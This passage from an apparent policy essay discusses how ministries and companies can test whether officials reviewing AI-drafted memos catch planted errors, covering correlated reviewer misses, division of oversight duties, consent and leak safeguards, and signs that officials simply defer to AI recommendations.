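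Such differences also matter if the ministry tests 20 officials to learn about 300. If half of the 20 caught 90% of the planted errors and the other half caught 10%, the ministry would learn only about as much from the 200 results as from 30 independent ones. The interval would widen to 33–67%.

A chief executive who approves 40 AI drafts a year would get only two blind tests at this rate, too few to measure one person's conduct. The company can instead test the executive's office as a single unit, including the staff who read the drafts first.

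### Three reviewers in a row

Most drafts that reach a minister or chief executive have already passed other reviewers. If three reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are independent, 6.4% of errors get past all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they all miss the same errors, 40% get through, the same as with one reviewer.

The truth is usually somewhere in between, because some errors are harder for everyone. Ghanem gives a formula for an AI author and its checker that also works for two reviewers:

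share missed by both = first miss rate × second miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two reviewers' miss rates rise and fall together from one error to the next. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones, and half of the errors are of each kind. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall. The covariance is 0.09, so the first two reviewers both miss 0.16 + 0.09, or 25%, of the errors instead of 16%. The table shows how many of 100 seeded errors get past three such reviewers.

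| | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | All errors left | Share this reviewer caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| After the first reviewer | 5 | 35 | 40 | 60% |
| After the second | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 | 38% |
| After the third | 0.05 | 17.15 | 17.2 | 31% |

About 17% of the errors get through, nearly three times the share that gets past independent reviewers. The third reviewer seems half as good as the first, although all three are equally able, because almost every error left by then is a hard one.

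A tester who wants to know how many errors leave the ministry should plant them before the first review and record who catches each one. If 34 of 200 get past everyone, the interval for the share missed is 12% to 23%, which is enough to reject the figure of 6.4%. A tester who wants to compare the last reviewer with the first has to plant some errors after the earlier reviews. The custodian should record that the earlier reviewers never saw those errors, so that nobody blames them.

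Adding reviewers can also make each one less careful. Suppose the first of three reviewers misses 40% of errors, and the other two trust the first and open only one draft in three. If they also miss 40% of the errors in the drafts they open, each misses 80% overall. Together, the three miss about 26% of errors (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is worse than a single reviewer who misses 20%.

### Details or delegation

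Before testing a minister, the ministry should decide what the minister vouches for by signing a draft. A minister can't recalculate every table, and few people would want one to try. But if the minister isn't vouching for the facts, someone else has to be responsible for them.

Gaube and colleagues say an organisation often has to divide oversight, with some people correcting individual outputs and others watching for problems across many of them. They warn that a badly designed system creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they can't prevent. A minister who has ten minutes to read a 12-page memo with no sources is in roughly that position. Ghanem also separates the operator, who approves individual actions, from the accountable owner, who sets the rules and answers for the results. On that view, the owner doesn't need to approve each action, but approval by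 an operator who lacks the time or skill to check should not count as oversight.

For most policy papers, it makes sense to test whether the minister confirms that someone competent has checked the facts. Each draft could arrive with a record of who checked it, what sources they opened and which version they read. The tester can then plant a faulty record, for example one that names a checker from the wrong department or predates the final draft. Sending the paper back counts as catching the error, and the minister can do this without doing any arithmetic.

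That test is worthless if the checkers sign off without checking the facts, so the ministry also has to plant factual errors for them. It should also test the minister on matters the minister can judge best, such as a draft that contradicts a promise the minister made last month or leaves out an option the minister asked for. A few reading checks in the summary would show whether the minister reads it.

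Approvers have less freedom to divide the work with a checker when a decision is about an individual. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a decision counts as human only if someone with the authority to change the outcome has considered the relevant data. A minister who relies on a checker's approval probably hasn't considered the data. The checker could be that person, but only if the ministry lets the checker overrule the AI.

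### Objections

#### Wasted senior time

An official who misses a planted error has to read the corrected draft. At the normal reading speeds given earlier, ten 12-page memos take 3 to 4.5 hours, so even an official who missed every error would spend less than a day a year on corrected drafts. The tester needs more time. If each error takes two hours to write, check and remove, 200 errors take 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's work.

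Critics could reply that approving routine drafts wastes senior officials' time. Ghanem predicts that when volumes are high, letting a system act within set limits and auditing a sample of its work will catch more errors than asking people to approve everything. Nobody has yet tested this prediction directly. The approach would be most useful for actions the ministry can easily reverse. For significant decisions about individuals, auditing a sample would not count as meaningful human involvement under the draft guidance, so the ministry would have to apply the safeguards for automated decisions.

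#### Deceiving elected officials

Ministers depend on officials for honest advice and answer to the public for what they do with it. Planting a false figure in a minister's papers is therefore more serious than planting one in a manager's. Officials should do it only if the minister has agreed in writing to the kinds of paper covered and can stop the programme at any time. When a new minister takes office, officials should ask for agreement again.

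Even if the minister consents, officials would hold a record of the minister's lapses, which they could use as leverage. An outside body, such as the state auditor, could run the minister's tests and give the results to the minister alone. A minister who doesn't consent can take an open test, or let the ministry test only the people who review drafts first.

Legislatures are harder to test, because one member can't consent for the others and a vote can take effect at once. A legislature that wants to test its members should use practice bills.

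#### Leaks

Someone may leak an altered memo, and a newspaper may report the false figure as real. The tester can limit the damage by never planting an error that would move markets, endanger security or accuse a named person. If a memo does leak, the ministry can use the sealed register to prove that it planted the figure.

A ministry might also try to excuse a real mistake by claiming it was planted as a test. To prevent this, an outside body should receive a dated record of each planted error before the draft reaches the approver. The ministry should announce the programme from the start, so that a leak does not make it look like a secret.

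#### Passing the test without judging the policy

An official can catch every planted error in a spending proposal and never ask whether the money should go somewhere else. The override measure that Pistillo and colleagues propose has the same limit, because a tester can plant only flaws clear enough to score.

The ministry can also look for evidence of judgement by recording, as Ghanem suggests, how often reviewers write down their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, and how often the two differ. Before opening a spending proposal, an official could note its main aim and the options worth comparing. If the official's final choice always matches the AI's and often differs from the note, the AI is probably shaping the decision, though its reasons may be good.

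The ministry could get stronger evidence from old cases. It could choose past decisions that had two defensible options, flip a coin to choose which one each AI draft recommends, as in Anthropic's experiment with analysts, and see whether officials follow the recommendation much more than half the time.
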